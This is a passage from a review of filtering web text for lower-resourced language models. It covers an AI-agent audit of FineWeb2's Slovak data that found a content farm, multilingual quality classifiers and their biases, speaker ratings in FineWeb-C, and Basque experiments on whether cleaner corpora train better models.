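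Stop-word lists have a similar weakness. In a Wikipedia consisting mostly of entries on regions and towns, the words for "region" and "population" could be frequent enough to count as stop words, and a page of statistics would then pass the test more easily than a story. The clean-up that fixed FineWeb2's Dagbani stop words would not help, because it mainly targeted English text, and template articles are in the right language.

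The size of this effect on real corpora is unknown. The researchers could measure it by computing the limits once from the raw Wikipedia and once from the cleaned one, then asking speakers of the language to read the pages on which the two resulting filters disagree.

### The Slovak content farm

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 shows how much machine-made text from the open web can pass the filters. Slovak has about five million speakers and 26.5 million documents in the corpus, so it is much better resourced than Cebuano or Greenlandic. In a 2026 audit, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, researchers gave an AI agent tools for searching this corpus and asked it to find systematic faults. They did not tell it which faults to look for or mention Czech, the closely related language most likely to be mixed in.

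The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could read at most 300 documents, but counting documents by website or date did not use up this allowance. When it suspected a fault, it wrote a condition to select the affected documents, counted them and read a sample. It then saved the condition as a test that anyone can rerun without a language model. The researchers ran the agent three times, and each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84.

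A native speaker then labelled samples from each finding, mixed with randomly chosen documents, without seeing where any of them came from. A document counted as bad if it was not mainly in Slovak or was unusable junk. The seven findings overlap in places:

| What the test selects | Share of documents | Bad, according to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosting | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
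| Pornographic spam, broad test | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Pornographic spam, outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Machine-translated health and lifestyle sites | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Pornographic spam, strict test | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Czech, or Czech mixed with Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| The same, without the content farm | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

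The labels supported six of the seven findings, which involve three separate problems: the content farm, pornographic spam and Czech text. The content farm was by far the largest, with 1.4 million documents on 2,851 hosts. Its site names combined random letters with phrases such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", and its pages strung together scraps about finance, news and unrelated questions. The pages averaged 1,011 words, compared with 438 for the whole corpus, so the farm supplied 12.3% of the corpus's words.

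FineWeb2's tests were unlikely to stop the farm's pages. The language identifier gave them an average confidence of 0.98, well above the Slovak cut-off of 0.667. Three other identifiers all labelled 87% of the pages as Slovak. Deduplication found almost no near-copies among them. A likely reason is that each page combined its scraps differently, like the shuffled news articles. The agent instead attributed the lack of near-copies to the random web addresses, but that is probably wrong, because MinHash compares text, not addresses.

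Stricter limits, applied to the whole corpus, would raise the farm's share from 5.3% to about 8.6%. The researchers tried requiring a confidence of at least 0.9, at most one near-copy and agreement among all three extra identifiers. These limits kept 86.6% of the farm's pages and 52.0% of the other documents.

The farm was almost absent before 2022. It reached 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl, then fell to 0.39% in the corpus's latest crawl, from 2024. A developer who had checked an earlier release would have found almost none of its pages. The agent's test identifies the farm by how its web addresses end, so it will catch the same farm in later crawls but not a new one on another hosting service.

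### Simple sampling did as well

To see what the agent added, the researchers gave the same language model, without tools, 300 preselected documents and asked it to propose tests. They repeated this with four ways of choosing the documents. They counted a test as supported if the speaker had labelled at least five of its documents and found at least half of them bad.

| Method | Documents read | Supported tests | Cost |
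|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest language confidence | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Random choice | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Identifiers disagree on the language | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Most near-copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

Reading the documents with the language identifier's lowest confidence scores produced more supported tests than any agent run, at less than half the cost. Even a random sample was enough to find the content farm, since about 16 of every 300 documents belonged to it. Together, the four sampling methods also found an advertising widget that the agent's three runs missed. The widget had been inserted into pages on many unrelated sites.

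The agent had the advantage of measuring how much of the corpus each fault affected and explaining why the filters had missed it. With the sampling methods, the researchers had to count the documents themselves. But the agent's explanation for the lack of near-copies was wrong, so its reports need checking.

These numbers are small, and one person supplied all 255 labels. After restoring labels they had lost, the researchers corrected two verdicts, which moved the best sampling method from a tie with the agent to first place. The comparison is too close to rank the methods firmly, but it gives no reason to prefer the expensive agent for finding faults.

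Once written, the seven tests together scan the full corpus in 0.7 seconds at almost no cost, whereas having the same language model read a short excerpt from every document would cost between about $12,000 and $90,000. The tests are fast because they use information that earlier processing had produced, such as language labels and counts of offensive words.

### Could an agent audit a language it barely knows?

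The agent was run only on Slovak, so the answer has to be inferred from which parts of its work required knowledge of the language.

The content farm was easy to find because thousands of oddly named sites had suddenly appeared on one free hosting service in 2022, which would look suspicious in any language. An agent could probably find similar farms in Hausa or Khmer from the same counts, provided the corpus was large enough for the pattern to show.

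The other findings relied on resources that many languages lack. The agent found Czech text using the labels of three extra language identifiers, and pornographic spam using a count of offensive words. Another team had added both the labels and the counts to the Slovak corpus. FineWeb2's own release does not include them, so five of the seven tests cannot run on it. A language like Dagbani may have no list of offensive words and no useful second identifier.

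Judging the text itself would be harder still. In a trial run, the agent noticed that all three identifiers mislabeled informal Slovak typed without accents as Czech. It concluded that about half of the documents it had selected were good Slovak and lowered its estimate of the test's precision to match. An agent with poor Slovak would probably have reported those documents as Czech. Language models are weak in some languages, as GPT-5's results on African languages showed.

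A poorly informed agent would therefore propose more false findings for speakers to reject. If a corpus has only a few hundred documents, a speaker could read all of it more quickly than they could check an agent's findings. Agents look most useful for mid-sized corpora, where they can point speakers to suspicious groups of pages. They would be much less reliable at recognising bad translations, the main problem in the Greenlandic case.

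### When machine-made text is worth keeping

The Slovak speaker rejected only one finding, which was about machine translation. Hundreds of seemingly unrelated sites carried what appeared to be Russian articles on health and lifestyle translated into Slovak. The agent reported them as a fault because they weren't originally written in Slovak, although it described the text as fluent and coherent. The speaker found only one of 14 samples bad, about the same rate as among random documents.

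The disagreement was partly over definitions, because the speaker's guidelines counted a decent translation as useful text. The speaker had also labelled 12 of the 14 samples before the researchers clarified that fluent pages count as junk if they exist only to place links or keywords, but later reviewed those labels and kept them. The result suggests that machine translation into Slovak can be good enough to pass as ordinary text. It doesn't show that the text is a safe source of facts, because no one checked whether the medical advice was right.

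These sites make up 0.28% of the Slovak documents but 3.2% of the words, so how developers settle this question affects a lot of text. A further run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, flagged another 903,273 documents, or 3.4% of the corpus, as machine-translated pages on the Slovak versions of foreign sites, but no Slovak speaker has checked them.

Machine-made text is potentially more useful in lower-resourced languages, but it is also less likely to be good. Without the flagged articles, Swahili Wikipedia's coverage of Chen's 150 concepts would fall from 106 to 62. Some of those articles probably give a model its only encyclopedic Swahili on their subjects. But translation programs learn from existing text, so they tend to be weakest in languages that have little of it, and Greenlandic is an example of how badly they can fail.

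Neither the Slovak audit nor the Wikipedia experiments tested whether training a model on translated text helps. The closest evidence is from Acehnese, where the removed articles resembled the work of bots. Including them improved a small model trained from scratch but made a larger one, already trained on other languages, perform worse. Most developers now start from a model already trained on other languages, which favours removing such articles, but one language is thin support for a general rule.

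## Quality classifiers that carry an English standard into other languages

Rule-based filters let through well-formed junk such as the Slovak content farm's pages. Many developers therefore also use a quality classifier and keep only the pages it scores highest. The best-known classifiers were made for English. Since 2025, researchers have tried four ways of extending them to other languages, and three of the four come from one laboratory at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

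### How a quality classifier is made

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built a separate classifier for each of 20 languages and released the filtered text as FineWeb2-HQ. They collected up to 80,000 examples of good text per language, including exam questions, conversations with chatbots, and instructions paired with answers. They used an equal number of random FineWeb2 pages as bad examples, assuming that most web pages are neither well structured nor rich in knowledge.

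Next, XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages, converts the first 512 tokens of each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even in different languages. The developers then train a small neural network to distinguish good examples from random pages by their embeddings and output a score between 0 and 1. They use it to score every page in the language and keep the highest-scoring pages, such as the top 10%.

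Developers can also train a classifier on scores from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of their English corpus, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B rate about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier, which needs far less compute, to predict these ratings.

### What the cut leaves

The English corpus FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, so keeping 10% would leave 1.5 trillion. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that score at least 3, has 1.3 trillion tokens according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a description of another corpus built from FineWeb. For a language with 20 million tokens, keeping 10% would leave 2 million, about the length of fifteen novels. Messmer and colleagues trained their test models on at least 70 billion tokens, which would require repeating those 2 million tokens 35,000 times.

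Messmer and colleagues kept a larger share of pages in languages with less text. They kept 10% in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, so that each language had about 70 billion tokens. They stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly after that. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, later kept only 10% of the Arabic pages and repeated that text ten times. The resulting model averaged 37.0% on their tests, compared with 37.6% when 56% of the pages were kept. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to prefer stricter filtering in a language with less text.

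Some developers set a minimum score instead of a share of pages to keep. *DAiSy* (2026), a study of data selection, applied a multilingual version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier to six large languages, including Chinese, German and French. Only 1.56% of the pages scored 3 or more, and they held about 1.7% of the tokens. In English, the same minimum kept nearly 9% of the tokens. The web in these six languages may have less text suited to schools, or the classifier may score similar text lower when it isn't in English. *propella-1* (2026) found that the mix of content in FineWeb2 differs considerably among six European languages, which supports the first explanation. It concludes that a single threshold can be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

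Keeping a fixed share of each language's pages, such as the top 10%, avoids this problem but assumes that every language has the same proportion of good pages. It may also work badly where many pages are labelled with the wrong language. A classifier that works across languages can give a high score to a good English article mislabelled as Dagbani. If the genuine Dagbani pages are mostly short and informal, the top 10% could contain a smaller proportion of Dagbani than the whole corpus. This is an inference from how the classifiers work, not a measured effect.

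### What counts as quality

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter like the one OpenAI used to select web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI's filter was a classifier that gave high scores to text resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. The researchers applied their filter to articles from American high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary acclaim. Developers have since changed their methods, but the study shows that a filter can favour some communities' writing even within one language and one genre.

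FineWeb-Edu has a narrower standard. Penedo and colleagues told Llama to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". To earn a third point, a page had to suit educational use and introduce key concepts from school curricula, so a good short story or match report may score lower than a dull summary of photosynthesis. The standard suits developers who want models to answer factual questions, but it does not measure how well a page is written in Hausa.

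Most lower-resourced languages have few exam questions or model ratings to learn from. For the Somali corpus *SomaliWeb v1*, Khalid Yusuf Dahir, an independent researcher who speaks Somali, used Wikipedia as the standard instead. Only 2,221 articles in the Somali edition had at least 200 words. Dahir collected the roughly 828,000 different five-character sequences in these articles and scored each page in the corpus by how many of its own sequences were among them:

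score = (different sequences on the page that also occur in the articles) / (all different sequences on the page)

Dahir dropped the lowest-scoring 15% of pages, about 145,000 documents, which put the cutoff at a score of 0.9029. Suppose a news report has 1,000 different sequences and names ten people and villages missing from the encyclopedia. If each name adds ten unfamiliar sequences, the report scores 0.900 and the filter removes it, however good its Somali. An encyclopedia with so few long articles lacks most local names. Dahir lists the lower scores for news with many Somali names among the corpus's limitations.

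The filter also removed 20.6% of the Wikipedia articles that had reached this stage, a higher share than it removed from HPLT v2 (18.2%) or from CC100 (5.8%), an older web corpus. The longer articles supplied the sequences, so they should all have had perfect scores, and the removed articles were probably short. A Somali speaker read 20 random pages from the finished corpus and found all of them well formed, but nobody read the discarded pages, as in the earlier audits.

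### Four designs

FineWeb2-HQ needs thousands of good examples in each language. Later designs reduce this need by applying one standard to many languages. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had language models rate pages in 35 European languages, a method they call JQL. Turki and colleagues pooled examples from more than a hundred languages to train a single classifier. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (October 2026) translated web pages into English and scored the translations with English classifiers.

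| Design | Training data for the classifier | Languages | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2-HQ | Up to 80,000 good examples per language, and as many random pages | 20, each with its own classifier | 1 billion parameters, up to 119 billion tokens |
| JQL | Model ratings of 500,000 pages | 35, sharing three small scorers | 2 billion parameters, up to 27 billion tokens |
| Pooled | Up to 100,000 good examples per language, and as many random pages | Over 100, sharing one classifier | 1 billion parameters, 103 billion tokens |
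| Translation | English scores for 5 million translated pages and 1 million English ones | English and 100 others, sharing one classifier | 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters |

In Chinese, German and French, models trained on FineWeb2-HQ needed about 15% as many tokens to match the scores of models trained on ordinary FineWeb2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where the filter removed less. MMLU questions were among the classifier's examples of good text, which could have helped it find pages containing the test answers. Messmer and colleagues therefore removed training pages that shared a 13-word sequence with a test, and the French scores barely changed, so copying does not explain the improvement. However, a classifier trained on exam questions may still select pages that resemble exams in subject and style, and the researchers measured success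 with exams.

For JQL, fifteen trained raters scored 511 English pages on the FineWeb-Edu scale, with three ratings per page. Ali and colleagues machine-translated the pages into 35 languages and looked for language models whose rankings of the translations closely matched the raters' rankings of the originals. They chose Gemma, Mistral and Llama, used them to rate more than 14 million real web pages, and trained three small scorers on a subset of those ratings. A page stayed in the corpus only if all three scorers put it above a set percentile.

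With the cut at the 60th percentile, JQL kept 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2's rules, and models trained on the filtered text had final scores 4.6% higher on average across 13 languages. At the 70th percentile, it kept 15.8% fewer tokens and raised the scores by 7.2%. Both score gains are relative to FineWeb2, not in percentage points. The looser cut matters more for languages with little text because it shows that a classifier can improve on rules without leaving less to train on. But the human ratings show only that the models used to rate pages score a translated English page much as people score the original. Nobody compared the models' ratings of pages written in Irish with those of Irish readers.

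Turki and colleagues compared their pooled classifier with one trained separately for each language in the manner of FineWeb2-HQ. The table shows the average test scores of models trained on the resulting text:

| Language | Ordinary FineWeb2 | Separate classifier | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
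| Arabic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.6% |

When the researchers retrained the separate classifiers on a different random sample of examples, scores changed by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic. Pooling therefore made no clear difference in French, and the Arabic gain of 0.5 points is hardly larger than the noise. Keeping 15% of the French pages instead of 10% helped more, raising the pooled classifier's score to 42.1%.

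The pooled training data is also less varied than the number of languages suggests. Nearly all the good examples in Somali, Maltese or Khmer come from the Aya Collection, a set of instructions and answers that Messmer and colleagues describe as AI-generated and without a guarantee of quality. It has exactly 3,572,365 examples in each of many languages, including Maltese, Khmer and Georgian, which suggests that most are machine translations of the same material. For Dagbani, all 12,848 examples come from a dataset of questions answered from Wikipedia. The Dagbani Wikipedia contained so much English that some of these examples may not be in Dagbani.

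The October design needs no examples of good text in the other languages. Sabolčec and colleagues took a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's pages in its 100 largest languages and had Qwen3-32B translate them into English. They told it to preserve the original style, including typing errors. Two English classifiers then scored the translations. One came from FineWeb-Edu, and the other, DCLM, gives high scores to text that resembles instructions and answers. The researchers then trained a new classifier to predict these scores from the embedding of the original page. Once trained, it needs no translation, so it can score billions of pages with little compute. The researchers translated web pages into English, rather than scored English pages into other languages, to keep the variety of the web in each language.

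They compared the resulting models with models trained on ordinary FineWeb2 text and on text from the two earlier EPFL designs:

| Test model | Ordinary text | FineWeb2-HQ | Pooled | Translation, FineWeb-Edu scores | Translation, DCLM scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 40.9% | 41.2% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 44.0% | 45.0% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
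| 8 billion parameters | 52.9% | 53.0% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The translation design does about as well as the pooled one without needing examples in each language. At the largest model size, the differences nearly vanish, partly because the filtered text made up only the last 63 billion tokens, after training on 9.5 trillion. The averages also overstate the benefit to other languages, because three of the nine tests are in English. For the smallest model, the FineWeb-Edu version gained an average of 5.4 points over ordinary text on those three tests, but only 1.7 on the six multilingual ones.

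### The case for transfer

The argument that quality signals transfer between languages is that if a chemistry lesson in Swedish and one in French have similar embeddings, a classifier that has learned to give the first a high score should do the same for the second. Some signs of a poor page are also much the same across languages. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages gave almost the lowest possible score to a French shop page that consisted of an empty basket and a list of brands, although the French classifier had ranked it among the top few per cent.

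Several experiments suggest that quality classifiers can work in languages they were not trained on. Turki and colleagues used the Nordic classifier to select French text, and the resulting model scored 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier and 39.5% for ordinary text. JQL's scorers outperformed FineWeb2's rules in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, none of which were in their training data. When Sabolčec and colleagues trained their classifier on English pages alone, the smallest test model averaged 40.8%, achieving most of the gain from training on all the languages.

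However, only the small scoring network had no earlier training in these languages. The embedding models had already learned from large amounts of French, Arabic and Chinese text. Languages that make up very little of an embedding model's training data lack this advantage. Ali and colleagues found that their scorers did markedly worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, and suggest that the embedding model was trained on too little text in those languages. Sabolčec and colleagues used a newer embedding model, mmBERT, which covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script, but its training data may include very little text for the smallest of them.

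It is also unclear what transfers between languages. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have learned the layout of Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers, which looks similar in every language, rather than any deeper sign of quality. They found a page of fluent French nonsense that the French classifier had ranked highly and the pooled classifier had scored lower. In a larger test with 10,000 generated nonsense texts, the pooled classifier's advantage held in French, was much weaker in Spanish and disappeared in Chinese. If the classifier recognised coherence in general, the advantage should have appeared in all three languages.

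A quality signal may transfer perfectly to another language and still favour the wrong text. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan sharply lowered the rank of a French report on a sprinter at the world championships and raised that of a page of psalms. In another experiment, Turki and colleagues trained their classifier to reject fluent text that they considered of little use, such as a French school's news about enrolment and a newspaper collection, which they call too local and short-lived. This approach raised the pooled classifier's scores by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Spanish. French has plenty of other text, but local news may be a large part of what people write in a smaller language, and scripture already dominates many of the smallest corpora. A filter that favours scripture over news would worsen that imbalance. The examples are individual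 pages, so they do not show how often classifiers rank text this way.

### Regional knowledge and the smaller languages

Sabolčec and colleagues tested directly for cultural bias by training small models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese and evaluating them on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions that cover regional knowledge. Models using the translation design averaged 36.0%, compared with 35.3% for those using the pooled classifier. This is a fairly good result for translation, because the pooled classifier was trained partly on INCLUDE questions. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of customs in different countries, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.6% with the translation design and 61.4% with the pooled classifier. The score was 59.3% with a version of the classifier trained only on English pages, which hints that translated pages from other languages help.

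The researchers conclude that their method adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the embeddings are unbiased. This leaves open whether the English standard itself is a problem. The two comparisons were with another quality classifier rather than with ordinary text, so they would not reveal a bias common to both classifiers. In the main experiments, filtering did not lower INCLUDE scores compared with ordinary text, which is reassuring for the languages tested. The results for single countries are too noisy to help. On the French part of CulturalBench, the translation design scored 57.1% and the pooled one 64.3%, which is consistent with a difference of one correct answer out of 14.

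The evidence is much weaker for smaller languages. The two larger models trained on text in all of FineWeb2's languages, but in natural proportions, and the average scores do not show the small languages separately. Beyond the 20 largest languages, Sabolčec and colleagues relied on comparing classifier scores. For languages such as Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, they had a language model write encyclopedia articles and found that the classifier scored these above ordinary web pages. This held even for languages missing from the classifier's training data, though the scores were lower for those languages.

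Telling an encyclopedia article from an average web page is easy, and most of the articles were about internationally known subjects, such as Marie Curie, Minecraft and the Grand Canyon, so the test could not show whether the classifier would recognise a good account of a local land dispute. The paper also did not report having speakers check the articles, so some of the Assamese text treated as good may have been poor.

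For languages outside the 100 largest, the researchers compared their classifier's scores with ratings from three language models that were given the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The scores and ratings rose and fell together in every case except one model's ratings in Asháninka, a language of Peru, and another's in Hote, a language of Papua New Guinea. But the models may understand languages this small poorly, and they could agree with the classifier because both respond to headings, numbers and familiar names. For their experiments, Sabolčec and colleagues kept 10% of the pages in every language. In the many parts of FineWeb2 with 100 documents or fewer, that leaves at most ten pages, and no speaker has checked the standard used to choose them.

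### FineWeb-C: ratings by speakers

In 2024, Hugging Face launched FineWeb-C, a project in which volunteers read web pages in their own languages, rate how educational they are, and flag text that is malformed or in the wrong language. By July 2025 the project had collected more than 50,000 ratings in 122 languages, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025). Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard* later listed 58,125 ratings from 452 people.

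That is an average of 476 ratings and fewer than four people per language. The original rule was to publish a language once it had 1,000 ratings, according to the entry *fineweb c* (2025) in the Danish government's data catalogue. At most 58 languages can have reached that number. The Tunisian Arabic part, for example, contains 529 pages.

Hugging Face's *fineweb-c* keeps every rater's label instead of merging them into one score, and records how far raters agreed when they flagged a problem, so users can measure agreement wherever several people rated the same page. They will probably find a fair amount of disagreement. In the JQL study, at least two of the three raters gave the same score on 78.5% of the pages, but on about one page in seven the highest and lowest ratings were three or more points apart. Those raters had attended a training session, which Ali and colleagues added because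 some people in a pilot had misunderstood the written instructions.

FineWeb-C's raters judge pages for educational value, so the dataset still applies the FineWeb-Edu standard. But they rate original pages, which may deal with subjects that English pages rarely cover. Hugging Face intended the ratings for building classifiers in more languages. The ratings are not in the listed training data for any of the four designs, and a few hundred are far too few to replace the tens of thousands of examples that FineWeb2-HQ used for each language. They could still be used for testing. Ali and colleagues chose their three judges with only 511 rated pages, so the 529 pages in Tunisian Arabic would be enough for a similar check on text not translated from English.

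## The Basque test: does cleaner text make a better model?

Developers filter web text because they expect models to learn more from cleaner text. The 2021 audit found only a correlation between data quality and translation scores. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) tested that expectation directly by training the same kind of model on cleaner and noisier text in Basque, which is spoken in northern Spain and south-western France.

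### A hand-picked corpus

The researchers built the EusCrawl corpus by choosing 33 websites with good Basque text, mostly local and regional news, instead of filtering Common Crawl. They wrote programs to extract the articles, and all the sites had licences that allow reuse. Much of EusCrawl's text was missing from mC4 and CC100, the two largest public web corpora of Basque. Common Crawl had never stored some of the missing text, and the two corpora's filters had wrongly removed some of the rest.

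Native speakers then read 100 documents from each of the three corpora without knowing which corpus they came from. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, compared with less than 33% for both mC4 and CC100. Many documents in mC4 and CC100 were incoherent, cluttered with menus or had no content, and mC4 also had a significant number in other languages. Most of the faulty EusCrawl documents were short template articles from Wikipedia, such as a two-sentence article about a genus of Brazilian lizards.

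The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on each corpus and another on the Basque Wikipedia alone. RoBERTa learns by guessing words hidden from a text, and developers use it to analyse text, not to write it. Each model then had further training on labelled examples for five tasks. The task scores are F1 scores, in per cent:

| | mC4 | CC100 | EusCrawl | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (millions) | 1,004 | 416 | 423 | 66 |
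| High-quality documents | under 33% | under 33% | 66% | not rated |
| Topics of news headlines | 75.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 80.4 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| Views on vaccines in tweets | 59.1 | 63.4 | 57.4 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 86.0 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 71.6 |
| Answering questions | 35.2 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 27.4 |
| Average of the five tasks | 67.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 |

The cleaner corpus did not produce a better model. EusCrawl has the lowest average score of the three large corpora, but the differences are too small to show that it was worse. Most of the gap comes from the vaccine task, which had only 313 test tweets and gave very different scores from one run to the next. Without that task, the averages are 69.2 for mC4, 69.0 for CC100 and 68.8 for EusCrawl. A larger model made more difference than the choice between these corpora, raising EusCrawl's average on all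 five tasks to 69.0.

### Size, range of topics, or the choice of test

Artetxe and colleagues conclude that the size of a corpus and its range of topics matter more than its quality. The model trained on Wikipedia, the smallest corpus and one of the narrowest, did much worse than the others. The model trained on EusCrawl, which is mostly news, scored highest on finding names but lowest of the three trained on large corpora on both sets of tweets, which fits the idea that the range of topics matters.

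The evidence about size is weaker. mC4 has more than twice as many tokens as CC100, but its model did no better. The amount of good text doesn't explain the scores either. If the speakers' ratings apply to tokens as well as documents, EusCrawl has about 280 million good tokens and CC100 fewer than 140 million, yet their models did about equally well. Wikipedia's low scores could be due to its size, its single genre or its template articles, and the experiment cannot separate these.

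The long training may also have hidden an advantage of clean text. Each model processed about 131 billion tokens, or roughly 310 passes over EusCrawl, 130 over mC4 and 2,000 over Wikipedia. With that much training, a model can probably learn most of what is useful in a noisy corpus, so a shorter run might have favoured EusCrawl.

None of the five tasks required the model to generate Basque text. A model can learn which words belong to sports news from a page cluttered with navigation menus, but it might reproduce the clutter when it generates text. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that quality could matter more for generation.

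Basque also has much more text available than most lower-resourced languages. Even CC100 has 416 million tokens of it, while most languages in the Pretoria group's African collection have fewer than a million. The noise was fairly mild too, so the result does not show that a model could learn Zhuang from Google's 2020 corpus, which was only 1% Zhuang.

### The same question in other European languages

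Two years later, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, repeated the comparison with more languages. Professional linguists rated 200 paragraphs per language from each of four web corpora. The researchers then continued the training of the multilingual model XLM-R on each corpus in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian and a combination of Serbian and Croatian. They ranked the resulting models on four tasks, with 1 as the best rank:

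| Corpus | Running text, average of seven languages | Average rank of its models |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

CC100 ranked first, although two other corpora were cleaner. Van Noord and colleagues suspect that CC100 benefited from XLM-R having originally been trained on it. OSCAR's small size put it at a disadvantage. After a fifth of the training, when size should have mattered less, OSCAR ranked about level with MaCoCu, and CC100 was still ahead.

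This comparison also left out the worst data. In mC4's Maltese, 164 of the 200 paragraphs were in the wrong language or not language at all, but the researchers did not train a Maltese model. Their results therefore suggest that moderate differences in quality have little effect, but do not show what happens when most of a corpus is wrong.

Corpora from different sources differ in topic and size as well as quality, so the effect of quality is hard to isolate. Daðason and Loftsson (2024), in *Text Filtering Classifiers for Medium-Resource Languages*, avoided part of this problem by using the same web text with and without filtering. For Icelandic, Estonian and Basque, they added text from mC4 to a carefully selected corpus in the same language. Their most successful filter, a simple statistical model trained on the selected corpus, discarded web pages whose wording it rated improbable. It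 removed about 45% of the web text.

For Basque, the selected corpus was EusCrawl. The scores are accuracy for word classes, F1 for names and the share of correctly labelled links between words for sentence structure:

| Training text | Word classes | Names | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl only | 96.9% | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| EusCrawl and unfiltered mC4 | 96.8% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| EusCrawl and filtered mC4 | 96.8% | 82.7% | 85.3% |

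Unfiltered web text made the model worse at finding names, and filtering recovered most of the loss. The extra text helped with sentence structure even without filtering. Across the three languages, adding unfiltered text significantly lowered four of the nine scores, while adding filtered text gave equal or better results on eight. Filtering therefore had a real but small benefit. The models had only 14 million parameters, about a ninth as many as a standard RoBERTa, and models this small may be unusually sensitive to noise.

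### Later Basque models

Researchers at the University of the Basque Country combined both kinds of source to build models that generate Basque. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) merged an updated EusCrawl with newspaper archives, books, Wikipedia and three web collections. Removing duplicates and filtering reduced the total from 2.96 billion words to 1.22 billion. The researchers then continued training Llama 2, a mainly English model, for about two passes over this text. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) used the same corpus for Basque models that follow instructions.

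The Latxa experiments show how much a stronger starting model can help, but they do not compare cleaner with noisier text. Trained on the same Basque corpus, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% on seven sets of tests, the 13-billion model 50.1% and the 70-billion model 61.1%. The larger models had learned more from other languages before they were trained on the Basque text. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how well the models write Basque.

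A filter can also make a corpus too uniform. The speakers who rated EusCrawl were told to mark dialect writing as a fault, although people do write in dialect. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) added 188 million words of social media posts and 21 million words of older books to the Latxa corpus. They trained RoBERTa models with and without this text and tested them on 15 tasks. With the extra text, the largest model's average score rose from 75.4% to 76.2%, while the smallest model's fell from 72.6% to 72.4%.

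Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit from varied text. However, most of the large model's gain came from one task, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, on which its score rose from 58.0% to 69.7%. Without that task, the averages are nearly equal, at 76.6% and 76.7%. On a test of logical inference in Basque dialects, the extra text lowered the score slightly, from 74.1% to 72.8%. There is little evidence that the informal and historical text helped the large model, though it did little harm.

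### A filter that discards half the good text

Suppose a corpus has 100 million tokens, half of them good. A filter raises the good share to 90% but discards half the good text. The filtered corpus then has 25 million good tokens and 2.8 million bad ones, 27.8 million in all.

If the developer trains on 100 million tokens in total, training can cover the original corpus once or the filtered corpus 3.6 times. The model sees 50 million good tokens with the original and 90 million with the filtered corpus, but the 90 million come from repeating the same 25 million. Which corpus is better depends on how much a model learns from repeated text.

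As an illustration, assume that each reading of a good page teaches the model 90% as much as the previous one, and that bad text teaches it nothing but does no harm. After *n* passes over *U* million good tokens, the total value is *U*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 10*U*(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This gives the following values, in millions of fresh good tokens:

| Tokens processed in training | Passes over original | Value | Passes over filtered corpus | Value |
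|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 50 | 3.6 | 79 |
| 500 million | 5 | 205 | 18 | 212 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 326 | 36 | 244 |

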